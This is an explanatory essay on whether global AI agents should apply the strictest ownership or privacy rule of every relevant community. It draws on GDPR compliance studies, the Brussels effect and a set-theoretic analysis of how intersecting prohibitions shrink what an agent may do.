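# Applying the strictest ownership or privacy rule everywhere as a default for global AI agents

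## What the strictest-rule default is and which problem it answers

The strictest-rule default is a policy for AI agents that deal with people in many countries. Wherever it acts, such an agent follows the most restrictive rule of any community or jurisdiction under consideration. If one country forbids an assistant to reveal a stranger's salary and another allows it, the assistant withholds the salary in both. The policy addresses the problem that people disagree about who may use a thing or know a fact, yet an agent that serves all of them has to act on somebody's rules.

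Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, define AI agents as systems that pursue complex goals by taking actions of their own, with only limited human oversight. They buy, book, send and delete things, and those with robot bodies pick things up. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) describes them as capable enough to act for users across much of their online lives, under a patchwork of rules like that for earlier technologies. An agent that is wrong about who owns something may hand it over, not just give a bad answer as a chatbot would. Gardhouse and colleagues recount how Anthropic's model Claude, running a vending machine at the headquarters of the *Wall Street Journal*, lost more than $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation 5.

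### Rules about things and rules about facts

*Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) defines a norm as a rule that sorts the possible actions in a situation into permitted, required and prohibited. Ownership norms cover who may use, take, lend, alter or give away a thing, and privacy norms cover who may learn, keep or pass on information about a person. Both kinds can be legal or social. Legal rules belong to a jurisdiction, which is a territory with its own law. Social rules belong to a community, which may be as small as one household and can extend across borders.

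An exclusive right is a right to keep others from using a thing or, for information, from knowing a fact. Someone who owns a drill and may refuse to lend it has this right. If custom obliges the owner to lend the drill to any relative who asks, the owner has a sharing obligation, which is a duty to let others use the thing or know the fact. Most real ownership mixes the two. Tan, Brawer and Scassellati note in *That's Mine! Learning Ownership Relations and Norms for Robots* (2018) that lawyers often treat ownership as a collection of rights and duties, which different people may hold in different circumstances.

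Contextual integrity, a theory by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, gives the most useful account of what an information norm contains. It holds that a flow of information respects privacy when it fits the norms of the setting it comes from. *Position* (Shvartzshnaider and Duddu, 2025) lists five things one has to specify before judging a flow: the sender, the recipient, the person the information is about, the type of information, and the condition under which it passes (the "transmission principle"). When a patient gives a doctor medical details for a check-up, the flow is appropriate. If the patient's employer received the same details from the same sender, the flow would probably break a norm. When a new practice breaks an established norm, the theory adds a second stage of assessment, which considers who gains and who loses, wider values such as fairness, and the purposes of the setting.

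Contextual integrity is somewhat at odds with the strictest-rule default. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu stress that privacy in this sense is not secrecy, so an agent that shares less information does not necessarily respect privacy more. Someone who adopts the default has to believe either that wrongly withholding information is usually safer than wrongly sharing it, or that the norms in question are mostly prohibitions.

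Laws and social norms also differ. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu observe that photographing a stranger on a train may be legal and still violate the stranger's privacy. Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) make the general point in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, a survey of ways to build legal rules into AI systems. They write that law leaves many moral questions unaddressed and encodes only a small part of a community's values. So "the strictest law" and "the strictest rule" are different standards. An agent that searched only statutes would take the photograph, while one that also considered social norms would often hold back. The second agent would have to find out what those norms are, which is difficult because most of them are unwritten.

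### Whose permission an act needs

An agent has to work out whose permission it needs before it acts, because by the time anyone objects, the food may be gone or the message read. Part of this is identifying the owner, an area where robotics has advanced quickly. In *COOL*, Huber, Hammele and Pirk (2026) built a robot that watches over long periods who drinks from which mug and picks up which bag, then labels each object as one person's, shared, or unknown. On a synthetic record of one day in a shared office, it answered every ownership question correctly, while a plain language model given the same record as flat text answered none correctly. In *Whose Is This?*, Hashimoto, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) worked on telling an owner from a borrower, such as a child using a parent's computer. Their system asks the household only when several owners remain plausible, and in a simulated home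 it identified the exact set of owners about 99% of the time.

Knowing who owns an object does not tell a robot which actions that ownership forbids. The prompt that *EgoAsk* (2026), a project on teaching household robots about personal belongings, uses to list what a robot still needs to find out includes the instruction "Do not merge ownership with sharing permission." The older robot of Tan and colleagues learned from people's corrections both who owned an object and which actions that ownership ruled out. One person stopped it as it was about to throw away an object, and when a second person later asked it to discard the same object, it refused. For simplicity, its designers gave it only prohibitions, and it treated anything that no rule forbade as allowed.

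That robot learned its rules from the people in the room. An agent used in a hundred countries usually has to start from something more general, and communities disagree about whether an absent owner's silence means yes. For legal rules, Kolt and colleagues write that an AI system will have to determine which jurisdiction applies to a given action and then apply that jurisdiction's rules. The candidates they list include the places where the system operates, where its servers are, where its developer, deployer or user is, and where the people affected by the action are. They leave open whether legislators, courts, developers or users get to choose among these. The strictest-rule default is one way to avoid choosing, because the agent treats every candidate as applicable and follows the strictest rule among them.

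### Three versions of the default

Under the default, the agent may perform an act in a given situation only if the rules of every community on a list allow it. Adding a community to the list can therefore remove options from the agent but never restore any. What the agent may do depends largely on which communities are on the list, and there are at least three ways to choose them.

1. **Strictest in the world.** Every jurisdiction counts, and every community too if social norms are included. The agent does not need to know where anybody is. A single prohibition anywhere binds it everywhere.
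2. **Strictest among the firm's main markets.** Only the places where the developer or deployer does most of its business count. A small country's rule drops out, even for an act inside that country, unless a larger market happens to share it.
3. **Strictest among the places linked to the act.** The list might hold the user's location, the location of the thing or the record, and the home of the person affected. A country with no connection to the act has no bearing on it.

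The main-markets version most resembles what firms do. *Top 12 data protection action items for global businesses*, by Determann, Doyle and colleagues, advises that compliance with two laws, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and California's Consumer Privacy Act, can serve as a common baseline for meeting requirements elsewhere. A baseline is weaker than a strictest rule, since a firm may still have to add to it locally. Firms also move away from such baselines when the laws diverge too far. The legal news service MLex reported that eBay's chief privacy officer, Anna Zeiter, had at first treated the EU's AI Act as a "global gold standard". Her team later switched to separate plans for the company's four main jurisdictions.

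All three versions assume that the relevant norms only limit what the agent may do. That assumption fails when a norm requires sharing, because refusing to share can then be a violation.

### The case for it

The arguments for the default are better than its bluntness suggests, though they do not all support the same version.

One problem the strictest-rule default answers is that an agent may not know which places a request involves. It may see little more than a text message and an account name. The user may be travelling, the owner of the thing may live abroad, and the person whom the request concerns may never have dealt with the agent. Carter points out in *Your AI Doesn't Know Where It Is* that AI systems now make decisions across multiple jurisdictions at once, under privacy law that legislators wrote with human decision-makers in mind. Kolt and colleagues suggest that a system could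 use geolocation, account information and contracts that name the governing law, but they add that the whereabouts of third parties complicate the matter. An agent that obeys the strictest rule in the world doesn't need to work out which places are involved. Still, complete ignorance must be rare. If the evidence leaves two or three countries possible, the agent can take the strictest rule among those, which is the linked-places version applied to uncertain links.

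Some violations also cannot be undone. A relative who has eaten the last of someone's food cannot return it, and a neighbour who has learned a salary cannot unlearn it, whereas a person who is refused can often ask again once the owner is home. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, make a related argument for preventing violations where remedies after the fact are weak. Their case concerns government agents, where official immunity and other doctrines weaken lawsuits, but the same reasoning applies to a leaked secret, which no court can make private again. It applies less well to a borrowed ladder, which can be returned. Irreversibility is therefore a reason to be strict about some acts, but not obviously about all of them.

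Another argument for the default is that users should be treated equally. If a person in Munich deserves a certain protection, it is hard to say why a person in Manila deserves less of it. Microsoft (2018) argued roughly this four days before the GDPR began to apply. It called privacy "a fundamental human right" and extended the regulation's core rights to its consumer customers worldwide, including the rights to know what data the company holds, correct it, delete it and take it elsewhere. In September of that year, Microsoft wrote that it had done this by choice, not because the regulation required it, and that two million Americans had used the tools for exercising these rights. This is a good example of equal protection, but it differs from an agent's refusal because customers who don't want to delete their data can ignore the right to do so. Users can't ignore a refusal in the same way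 when their agent declines to act because of a rule in a country they have never visited.

The last argument is that a single worldwide rule makes an agent easier to test. Law varies by jurisdiction, which O'Keefe and colleagues list as an inherent limit of many tests of legal AI. With a single rule, an auditor needs only one set of correct answers, and a failure in one country counts as a failure in all of them. Developers also get a simpler specification. The main-markets version keeps most of this benefit, but the linked-places version loses most of it because the correct answer again depends on the facts of each case.

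The arguments support different versions of the default. The arguments from ignorance of place and ease of audit favour a long, fixed list of communities. The argument from irreversibility supports strictness only where a mistake would last, so it best fits a rule based on the particular act.

### Where the idea comes from

No author appears to have proposed the strictest-rule default for ownership norms. In the nearest legal literature, O'Keefe et al. (2025) argue in the *Fordham Law Review* for AI agents that refuse to break the law, but they leave open which laws such an agent should follow. They suspect that obeying "literally every law" would be too burdensome. They are considering the number of laws in a single country, and a worldwide list would add to the burden. Strictness is not a standard way of settling conflicts between norms either. *A Defeasible Deontic Calculus for Resolving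 Norm Conflicts* (2024) lists three common heuristics, which prefer the more specific norm, the more recent one, or the one backed by the higher authority.

The nearest precedent is corporate privacy practice, including Microsoft's 2018 decision and, more broadly, the Brussels effect, in which EU rules spread beyond the EU because firms apply them worldwide or other states copy them. For AI agents, the closest proposal is Navaie's *From Rights to Runtime Privacy Engineering for Agentic AI*, which would base an agent's privacy controls on the GDPR and connect them to privacy statutes elsewhere, including California's and Brazil's. This proposal starts from one demanding law rather than looking for the strictest rule, and it covers information but not physical objects.

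### Two cases

Two cases illustrate the problem. In the first, a household robot is alone with a visiting cousin, who asks for the leftovers in the fridge and then for a drill to fix a loose shelf. Both belong to a member of the household who is on a plane and can't be reached. The robot is sure who owns them but has never been given instructions about guests. In the cousin's family, relatives take what they need and would find it slightly insulting to be asked for permission, while the owner grew up with the rule that you ask first. The company that built the robot is in a third country.

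In the second, a user asks an assistant what a named neighbour earned last year. The user recently moved to the street from abroad. Suppose the user's former country publishes income figures from tax returns, while the country where both now live treats them as confidential. In contextual integrity terms, the neighbour is the subject, last year's income is the type of information, the assistant is the sender and the user is the recipient. The transmission principle is unspecified because the user has not said what the figure is for. The assistant could look for the number, estimate it from the neighbour's job title, or decline.

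Under the strictest-rule default the agent would consult every community on its list before it answered either request. Three rival policies would each consult only one:

- The user's home norm: the agent follows the rules of the community that the person making the request comes from.
- The norm of the place: it follows the rules that hold where the act happens, whoever is asking.
- The norm of the person affected: it follows the rules of the community to which the drill's owner, or the neighbour, belongs.

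## Why firms apply one strict standard worldwide, and how often they do

Companies' response to the GDPR, which began to apply in May 2018, is the nearest thing to a trial of the strictest-rule default. The regulation covers companies established in the EU, wherever their customers live, and companies elsewhere that offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour. It doesn't cover dealings between companies outside the EU and people outside the EU, so if those dealings changed anyway, firms were following a strict rule where no law required it. Measurements of how often this happened are mixed, though lawyers and politicians often assume it was widespread.

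### Bradford's theory

The theory behind that belief comes from Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, who argued in *The Brussels Effect* (2012) that the EU can export its rules without treaties or other governments' cooperation. Her idea extends the older "California effect", named after the strict car-emission standards that California began adopting in the 1960s, which then spread across the United States. Bradford calls the effect de facto when firms apply EU rules elsewhere and de jure when other governments adopt similar laws. An agent that followed the strictest rule everywhere would resemble the de facto kind.

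Bradford (2021), in *The European Union in a globalised world*, sets out five conditions that a jurisdiction has to meet all at once:

1. Its consumer market is so large that global firms can't afford to stay out of it.
2. It has regulatory capacity, meaning institutions with the expertise and the legal power to enforce rules.
3. It has the political will to make stringent rules.
4. The rules apply to inelastic targets, which can't move away to escape them. Consumers mostly stay where they live, whereas capital can go elsewhere.
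5. Production is non-divisible: firms find it impossible or unprofitable to run different standards in different markets.

According to Bradford, the fifth condition explains more than any other in the theory, because it shows why firms treat everyone alike in some areas and take advantage of laxer rules in others.

Non-divisibility can be legal, technical or economic. A global merger is an example of the legal form, because two companies can't merge in one country and stay separate in another. They have to satisfy the most demanding authority or give up the deal. In the technical form, a firm can't easily separate its service by market. Bradford thinks this is often true of data privacy, because the GDPR requires "privacy by design" and engineers then build the product to a single standard. In the economic form, a firm could separate its markets, but it would lose too much of the saving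 from large-scale production to make that worthwhile.

Bradford also allows that some firms could cheaply make separate versions of their product for different markets but choose not to. Some want a uniform brand, and some don't want to tell customers elsewhere that their interests count for less than Europeans' do.

### The firm's choice as an inequality

Once a firm has decided to serve the strict market, it has two costs to compare. Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, call them the costs of differentiation and of non-differentiation. Let *D* be the yearly cost of building and running separate versions, and let *L* be the yearly value that the firm loses by serving the strict version where nobody requires it. One worldwide standard wins when

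*D* > *L*

The cost of making the strict version does not appear, because the firm pays it either way.

As an example with invented figures, a company sells a shopping agent to 20 million people in a strict market and 100 million people elsewhere. The strict rule stops the agent from looking at what other members of the household have bought, and without that information the company earns 10 cents less per user per year. *L* is then 100 million × $0.10, or $10 million. If the company can comply by switching on a filter for users in the strict market, at a cost of $2 million a year, *D* is smaller than *L* and it runs two versions. If compliance instead means training and maintaining a second model for $60 million a year, *D* is larger and everyone gets the strict version.

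*L* can also be negative. If customers outside the strict market want the protection, the firm earns more from the strict version there too, and will adopt it worldwide even if splitting costs nothing. Bradford's point about reputation applies here.

*D* includes the risk of sorting users wrongly. *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance* (Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues, 2022) points out that in 2018 firms outside the EU often couldn't tell whether a regulator would decide they were targeting people in the EU. Fines could reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever was higher. A firm might also comply early because it expected other countries to copy the law, or because it hoped to enter the EU later and didn't want to rebuild its website then.

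A firm can also leave the strict market. Let *R* be what it would earn there with the strict version, and *C* the cost of making that version. Staying pays only if *R* exceeds *C* plus the smaller of *D* and *L*. In the invented example, if *R* is $40 million and *C* is $15 million, the company with the $2 million filter stays and keeps $23 million. If *C* rises to $45 million, it withdraws the agent from that market.

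### What an AI agent can split by location

The EU and the companies that sell AI agents mostly meet the market conditions. The Centre for European Reform's *If the “Brussels effect” fades in tech markets* (2025) puts the EU's share of the world's service imports at about 30%, and Europe's share of revenue at 22% for Meta and 24% for Apple. The users are also an inelastic target.

Bradford's conditions hold much less well in the case of the cousin who wants to borrow a drill. No regulator enforces the custom of asking first, and no robot maker risks losing a market by ignoring it. The conditions hold better for the neighbour's salary wherever a privacy law with real fines covers it. Bradford's mechanism could therefore carry some legal privacy norms abroad, but it gives little reason to expect the same for social norms about ownership.

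Whether an agent is divisible depends on where in the system the rule is applied. At run time, after training has finished, a company can give the same model different written instructions in different countries or filter its output for only some users. Either method can be used to apply a rule only to users in the territory that requires it, which is called geofencing, and *D* is small for rules of this kind.

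Training is harder to split by country. A law that limits training data affects the model's weights, the numbers that are set during training and determine how the model behaves. The developer can't remove one country's data from the weights whenever a user crosses a border, so two incompatible rules about training data may require two models.

Siegmann and Anderljung called a split of this kind "early forking", in which the developer changes a fundamental feature early in development and may then have to maintain two sets of technology in parallel. They wrote in August 2022, before ChatGPT, about a draft of the EU's AI Act. They expected the cost of forking to push firms towards a single EU-compliant product in some fields, including medical devices and some systems for managing workers. They thought this less likely in more regional markets, such as credit scoring. They also suggested that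 developers of general-purpose models might want products built on those models to meet certain EU requirements by default.

Rules about who may borrow a drill or learn a salary seem mostly to be the kind that can be set at run time. A developer can instruct one model to ask the owner first in one country and give it a different instruction in another. A household robot's body is about as hard to vary by country as a car, but its lending rules are in software, so cost alone gives its maker little reason to apply the strictest lending rule worldwide.

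Agents do face something like Bradford's merger problem, though. Suppose an agent sends a single message with a colleague's travel plans to both a hotel in one country and a client in another. It can't apply a strict rule to one recipient and a looser rule to the other, because both receive the same message. Geofencing by the user's location doesn't help, because the colleague whom the rule protects may be in a third country. This is a reason to apply the strictest rule among the countries linked to the message, but not to consult the rules of unrelated countries.

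### Privacy policies and requests for data

The strongest evidence against widespread worldwide adoption comes from the study *The Missing "California Effect" in Data Privacy Law*, which the legal scholar Jens Frankenreiter summarised for ProMarket. It used the privacy policies of about 700 online services, collected weekly for two years. Many US services changed their policies around the time the GDPR took effect, but the changes were markedly smaller than those in policies for EU customers. Services with many EU customers generally made some effort to meet the new requirements, but worded their policies so that some of the most important rights did not apply to anyone outside the EU.

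Google and Facebook, the usual examples of worldwide adoption, were outliers. Facebook announced its worldwide changes during the Cambridge Analytica scandal, when it had reason to reassure the public regardless of the cost of running two systems. Frankenreiter also doubts the cost explanation because, if hundreds of smaller services could cheaply tell Europeans from Americans, Google and Facebook surely could too.

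The other exceptions were dating services and pornography sites, which seemed especially likely to offer GDPR-style protection everywhere, possibly because their customers care so much about privacy. In the inequality, their *L* was probably negative. Microsoft may have extended GDPR rights to consumers worldwide for a similar reason, since it advertised the decision as a matter of principle. These are all promises, though, and a privacy policy is weak evidence of what a company does with data.

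Mahieu, Asghari and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring the Brussels Effect through Access Requests*, came closer to observing what companies do. In April and May 2018, nine people in Canada and eight in the EU sent 80 requests to 35 airlines and social media companies for copies of the personal data the companies held about them. Canada made a good comparison because its federal privacy law had not changed in any relevant way.

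Twenty companies received requests from both Europe and Canada. Twelve sent both requesters the same or a very similar answer. Of the other eight, four were more helpful to the European and four to the Canadian. The answers had also improved since 2013. Social media companies gave helpful responses to 1 of 11 Canadian requests that year and to 5 of 21 in 2018. Mahieu and colleagues fitted a statistical model to 124 requests from the two years and put the probability of a Brussels effect at 82%. The result is suggestive, but the sample is small.

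The study tested people's right to see their own data, which Canadians already had by law. The companies were therefore getting better at obeying Canadian law, rather than giving Canadians a new European right. Mahieu and colleagues credit the prospect of large GDPR fines for the improvement, which gave companies a reason to build a working procedure they could then use for everyone.

Their comparison of privacy policies agrees fairly well with Frankenreiter's. Most companies showed Canadians and Europeans the same policy, which usually became longer and more detailed. But some limited certain rights to certain places. WeChat, for example, stated that its section on users' rights applied only to EU residents.

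Mahieu and colleagues explain the pattern by separating policy, procedure and practice. A policy describing how a company processes data is expensive to write, but publishing it in another country costs almost nothing. An automated procedure for answering requests is also cheap to extend. Changing the practice, meaning what the company does with the data, can cost money in every market where the data bring in revenue. The researchers saw no sign that companies had changed their practices, but the policies and answers were too vague to rule it out.

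### Tracking on websites

Peukert and colleagues followed 110,706 websites from May 2017 to November 2018 and counted the outside domains that each site contacted when its home page loaded. Websites contact these third parties for things such as advertisements, visitor statistics and videos, and each contact can pass on information about the visitor. The table gives their estimates of the immediate change when the GDPR took effect.

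| Location of the website's owner | Audience | Does the GDPR apply? | Change in third-party domains contacted | Change in those that set cookies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | EU | Yes | −7.6% | −10.4% |
| EU | Outside the EU | Yes | −4.9% | −6.5% |
| Outside the EU | EU | Yes | −4.5% | −7.0% |
| Outside the EU | Outside the EU | No | −2.2% | −3.1% |

The bottom row shows the Brussels effect, which was real but small and didn't last. By November 2018, the sites outside the GDPR's reach were contacting more third parties than before the law took effect. Their use of third-party cookies also returned to its earlier level, at least until October. Use of these cookies then fell in all four groups, possibly because Safari and Firefox had started to block them.

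Most of the change came from less popular websites, which fits poorly with a theory usually illustrated with global giants. Peukert and colleagues are cautious about saying the GDPR caused the change, because they had no proper control group. However, they found no significant change among piracy sites, which operate in a legal grey area and had little reason to care about the GDPR.

### Consent banners

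More recent studies have counted cookie consent banners. For *Global Web, Local Privacy?*, Yu, Yin and Zimmeck (2026) visited 525 globally popular sites in January 2025 from servers in ten countries, two of them (Germany and Spain) in the EU. Of the 420 sites that loaded in every country, 119 (28%) showed a banner in all ten and 97 showed none anywhere. Another 68 showed one only in Germany and Spain, and 39 showed one in those two countries and one other.

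Local law, rather than a Brussels effect, may explain some of the 28%. Most of the ten countries have laws that require some kind of notice or consent, so a site may show a banner in Brazil partly because of Brazilian law. But South Korea suggests that local law often has little influence. It requires opt-in consent much as the EU does, yet only 1.8% of the most popular sites with Korean addresses showed a banner there. The globally popular sites showed banners at a fairly uniform rate of 37% to 46% across the eight countries outside the EU. Yu and colleagues think some of these sites' operators may be following EU requirements everywhere.

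The same sites also made fewer tracker connections when visited from the EU, averaging 4.8 from Germany or Spain and 9.7 from the other countries. Yu and colleagues conclude that EU law works mainly as a "Brussels shield" that protects people inside the EU and does much less for anyone else. The technology for treating visitors differently by location is easy to buy. In nearly a quarter of the visits, the site contacted a geolocation address belonging to OneTrust, a company that supplies consent banners.

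Prasad, Vora and colleagues (2026), in *RegTrack*, found a similar divide. They visited 743 popular sites from eight locations, and 60–61% of the sites showed banners to visitors in France, Germany and Ireland. Of the 118 sites with servers in the United States, 61–64% showed a banner to visitors from the EU, but only 27–40% showed one to visitors from elsewhere. For sites with servers in the EU, the figures were 60–62% and 42–44%. The gap among EU-hosted sites is surprising, because the GDPR covers a company established in the EU wherever its visitors are. Some of these sites may be geofencing where the law doesn't allow it, although a server's location doesn't prove where the site's owner is established.

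A European-style consent banner can also spread to other places without the protection that should come with it. On sites with banners, Prasad and colleagues counted an average of 9.3 advertising and tracking domains in France before the visitor clicked anything, and 33.9 after the visitor accepted everything. In Ohio the numbers were 48.5 and 56.2, so most of the tracking had started before the visitor answered.

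There is less evidence about the EU's AI Act. Hajdari's *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules* reports on a Thomson Reuters Foundation analysis of 2,973 companies, which found that 47% of the firms citing the Act in their disclosures have their headquarters outside the EU. Those foreign firms make up only about 3% of the sample, because 13% of the companies had a formal AI governance framework and 53% of those cited the Act. The Act probably binds many of them anyway, since it covers AI systems used in the EU wherever their makers are. A company can also cite the Act without changing anything for users in other countries.

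### Why the findings differ

The studies measured different things, so they disagree less than they appear to. Some changes affect all visitors because they share the same technology. When a website removes an advertising company's code from its page, the code disappears for everyone unless the site does extra work to restore it for Americans. Peukert and colleagues found that vendors whose policies disclosed the collection of personal data received about 6% fewer requests after the GDPR. A website can share legal responsibility for what its vendors do, so dropping a doubtful vendor was an easy way to reduce risk.

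Firms can apply rights and banners to each user separately. A firm can restrict a right with a sentence in its policy, or check a visitor's internet address before showing a banner. *D* is then close to zero, while every right that a customer exercises costs the firm something. This would explain why Frankenreiter found so many rights limited to EU users during the same months in which Peukert and colleagues found less tracking outside the EU.

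Timing probably matters too. Peukert and colleagues observed only the GDPR's first six months, when firms were still unsure how far it reached. By January 2025, firms had been able to build or buy a geofence for more than six years.

An agent's refusal to lend a drill or reveal a salary is more like a website banner than like shared code, because it happens one user at a time and the company can turn it on or off by location. If AI companies behave as websites have, most will have their agents refuse where a rule requires it and help everywhere else. The likeliest exception is a habit of refusing learned in training, because the model would have it in every country.

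### Withholding the product

Some firms respond to a strict rule by keeping their product out of the market. Mahieu and colleagues note that when the GDPR arrived, a number of websites, including US news sites, blocked visitors from the EU. The Centre for European Reform gives more recent examples from AI. In 2024 Apple decided not to offer its AI services to consumers in the EU, when technology firms were blaming new EU laws for such decisions. OpenAI suspended its services in Italy after the Italian data protection authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' personal data.

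Firms that withhold services because of strict rules have usually done so only temporarily or to a limited extent. Meta, for example, delayed its social network Threads in the EU but did not cancel it. The Centre for European Reform says that, until recently, many firms that threatened to leave Europe or hold back new services backed down. A manufacturer that finds EU rules too burdensome can ship its goods elsewhere, but an online service can usually reach customers elsewhere already, so it only loses revenue by leaving the EU.

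Firms have also limited some changes to the EU. After EU antitrust action, Microsoft produced editions of Windows without its own media player or browser, and Google changed how it listed comparison-shopping sites. The Centre for European Reform suggests that when a rule annoys or confuses customers, reputation becomes a reason not to apply it worldwide. In that case *L* is large, so even an expensive geofence is worth the money.

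Withholding a product from a strict country can weaken the strictest-rule default, depending on which version the agent follows. If the agent follows the strictest rule among the firm's main markets, the firm can loosen it everywhere by leaving the strictest market. People in that market then lose the product, and the agent no longer applies their stricter protection to people elsewhere. If the agent follows the strictest rule in the world, leaving a country doesn't loosen the agent's rule, because that country's law still counts.

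### Where the analogy fails

A firm that applies the GDPR worldwide adopts one known rule, with a published text and authorities that interpret it. Under the default, an agent has to combine the rules of many communities, and if social norms count, most of those rules are unwritten.

The purpose also differs. A firm accepts the strict rule to gain or keep a market, and the inequality includes only the firm's own costs and revenues. A neighbour whose salary an assistant reveals may not be a customer, in which case the harm counts only if a regulator might fine the firm or newspapers might report the story. A community of a few thousand people with a strong norm about borrowing barely affects the calculation. The default is meant to stop an agent from wronging such people, whether or not they matter commercially.

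Firms can also choose which strict rules to apply worldwide. Bradford notes that technology companies have not done this with China's stricter rules on online speech, because they prefer to be associated with the values behind the EU's rules. An agent that always followed the strictest rule could not make that choice. Frankenreiter warns that repressive rules could spread in the same way as protective ones.

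Applying the strictest ownership or privacy rule everywhere would therefore usually go against a developer's commercial interest. Run-time rules are cheap to geofence, and most firms that could geofence the GDPR's rights did so. A developer would need a moral reason to apply the strict rule everywhere, or customers who wanted it for themselves.

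## How an agent would work out the strictest rule

Often no community on an agent's list has the strictest rule, because two communities' rules each forbid something the other allows. The agent then has to combine prohibitions from several communities into one rule.

Prohibitions are the simple case, because adding a duty to share can leave the agent with nothing it may do.

### Comparing two rules

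A community's permitted set contains all the acts that its rules allow in a given situation. Write *P*ⱼ for the permitted set of community *j*. Rule *j* is at least as strict as rule *k* when *k* allows everything that *j* allows:

*P*ⱼ ⊆ *P*ₖ

The relation "at least as strict as" is a partial order, which means it has three properties. Every rule is at least as strict as itself. If *j* is at least as strict as *k*, and *k* is at least as strict as *l*, then *j* is at least as strict as *l*. Two rules that are each at least as strict as the other allow exactly the same acts. Numbers ordered by size also have these properties, but one of any two different numbers is always larger, whereas two different rules can each permit acts that the other forbids, so that neither is stricter.

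The table applies this to the cousin and the neighbour's salary, with three invented communities.

| Act | Community A | Community B | Community C | All three combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give the cousin the owner's leftovers | allowed | allowed | forbidden | forbidden |
| Lend the cousin the drill without asking the owner | forbidden | allowed | forbidden | forbidden |
| Lend the cousin the drill after the owner agrees | allowed | allowed | allowed | allowed |
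| Tell a user what a neighbour earned | forbidden | forbidden | allowed | forbidden |

A is stricter than B, since B allows everything that A allows and one thing more. A and C are not comparable, because each allows something the other forbids (the leftovers for A, the salary for C). Counting prohibitions doesn't show which rule is stricter. C forbids two of the acts and B only one, yet C isn't stricter than B, because C allows an agent to reveal the salary and B doesn't.

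A single strictest rule exists only if one permitted set lies inside all the others. If the agent's list contains just A and B, that set is A's. Once C joins the list, no set qualifies, and the default follows the intersection, meaning the acts that every community allows:

*P*₁ ∩ *P*₂ ∩ … ∩ *P*ₙ

In the table, the only act that all three communities permit is lending the drill after the owner agrees. Each community also permits other acts, so the agent is following a composite rule that none of them has adopted.

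The strictest rule also depends on how the agent describes an act. Many ownership norms forbid taking things without asking but allow it once the owner agrees. If the agent treats "lend the drill" as a single act, it may conclude that lending is forbidden. If it separates lending with permission from lending without, the strictest rule is often "ask first", which causes little delay when the owner answers messages but much more when the owner is on a plane.

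### Composite rules in practice

Rules with several parts are especially likely to be incomparable. *Analysis of Privacy Policies to Enhance Informed Consent (Extended Version)* (Pardo and Le Métayer, 2019) presents a formal language for privacy policies that specify the type of data, who may collect it and under what condition, the purposes, a deletion date and any onward transfers. In its example, a parking company wants to use number plates for commercial offers until 21 March 2019 and to pass them to a sister company. Alice, a driver, accepts offers until the same date, but only while her car is in Lyon, and she allows no transfers. Her policy is stricter because it is at least as strict as the company's on every part. If the company had planned to delete the plates a month earlier than Alice required, neither policy would have been stricter overall.

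The company can then compute a "join" of the two policies and send it to Alice for her consent. Pardo and Le Métayer give an example of a join that provably preserves the driver's preferences. Both sides see the combined policy before it binds them, whereas a hundred communities could not all review one while a cousin waits for a drill.

*A Policy Profile for Croissant* (Chernov, 2026) reports incomparable rules in software that controls access to scientific datasets. Some rules concern the person or program making the request, while others concern the state of the data, such as whether it has passed quality control. Neither kind is stricter than the other, because a system that checks only one lets through some requests that the other would refuse. Household norms can differ in the same way if one community limits who may borrow and another limits what anyone may lend.

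The GDPR and the California Consumer Privacy Act are each stricter than the other on some point. California accepts opt-out as a form of consent, as Pardo and Le Métayer note, whereas the GDPR requires opt-in. A business in California can generally sell an adult customer's data until the customer objects, while a firm that relies on consent under the GDPR must get it first. But the California Act is stricter after a customer refuses. Once a customer opts out of the sale of their data, the business must wait at least 12 months before asking again. The GDPR in its original form sets no fixed waiting period.

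An agent that followed both laws would ask before selling anyone's data and, after a no, would not ask again for a year. Neither the EU nor California adopted that combination. It seems harmless, but California's long wait makes most sense where a business can sell data without asking, so that refusing is the customer's main protection. The composite adds the wait to a system that already requires the business to ask first. More generally, a community may tolerate a strict rule on one matter because it has a relaxed rule on another, and a composite keeps the strict rule but drops the relaxed one. Nobody has lived under the resulting set of rules, and no court or village elder has experience interpreting it.

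### How quickly the permitted acts run out

The size of the intersection depends on how much the prohibitions overlap. Suppose that each of *n* communities forbids a share *f* of all possible acts, and that the prohibitions are independent, so that one community's ban on an act makes a ban elsewhere neither more nor less likely. The share of acts that remains is

(1 − *f*)ⁿ

If *f* is 2%, an illustrative figure, the share left after a hundred communities is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%. The table compares this with the two extremes.

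| Communities on the list | All forbid the same 2% | Independent prohibitions | Prohibitions never overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 98% | 98% |
| 3 | 98% | 94% | 94% |
| 10 | 98% | 82% | 80% |
| 50 | 98% | 36% | 0% |
| 100 | 98% | 13% | 0% |

Each community in the table allows 98% of acts, yet an agent that follows the rules of enough communities can be barred from nearly everything. Overlap hardly matters for a short list. An agent that consults three places linked to an act keeps at least 94% of its options in every column, which gives the linked-places version a considerable advantage over the strictest rule in the world.

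Real norms surely overlap more than independent ones would. Walking off with a stranger's bag is wrong almost everywhere, and countries copy one another's privacy laws. But partial overlap helps only to a limited extent. Suppose that three quarters of each community's prohibitions are common to all 100 communities, and that the remaining quarter, covering 0.5% of acts in each community, is local and independent. The shared prohibitions then rule out 1.5% of acts and the local ones about 39%, which leaves about 59% permitted everywhere. So even if communities agree about most things, how many acts are permitted everywhere depends largely on their local rules.

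When a community is added to the list, the agent loses only the acts that this community forbids and no other community on the list does. Adding a country whose statute copies the GDPR rules out almost nothing new, whereas adding a small community with one unusual custom may rule out more than adding a large country. The main-markets version of the default probably rules out fewer acts, because its list is short and the laws on it are similar.

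Nobody appears to have measured how far ownership and privacy norms overlap across the world. Weighting each act by how often people request it would measure what users lose better than a simple percentage of acts would. A ban on handling a particular ritual object might never affect a household robot, while a ban on giving relatives food without asking the owner could come up every day.

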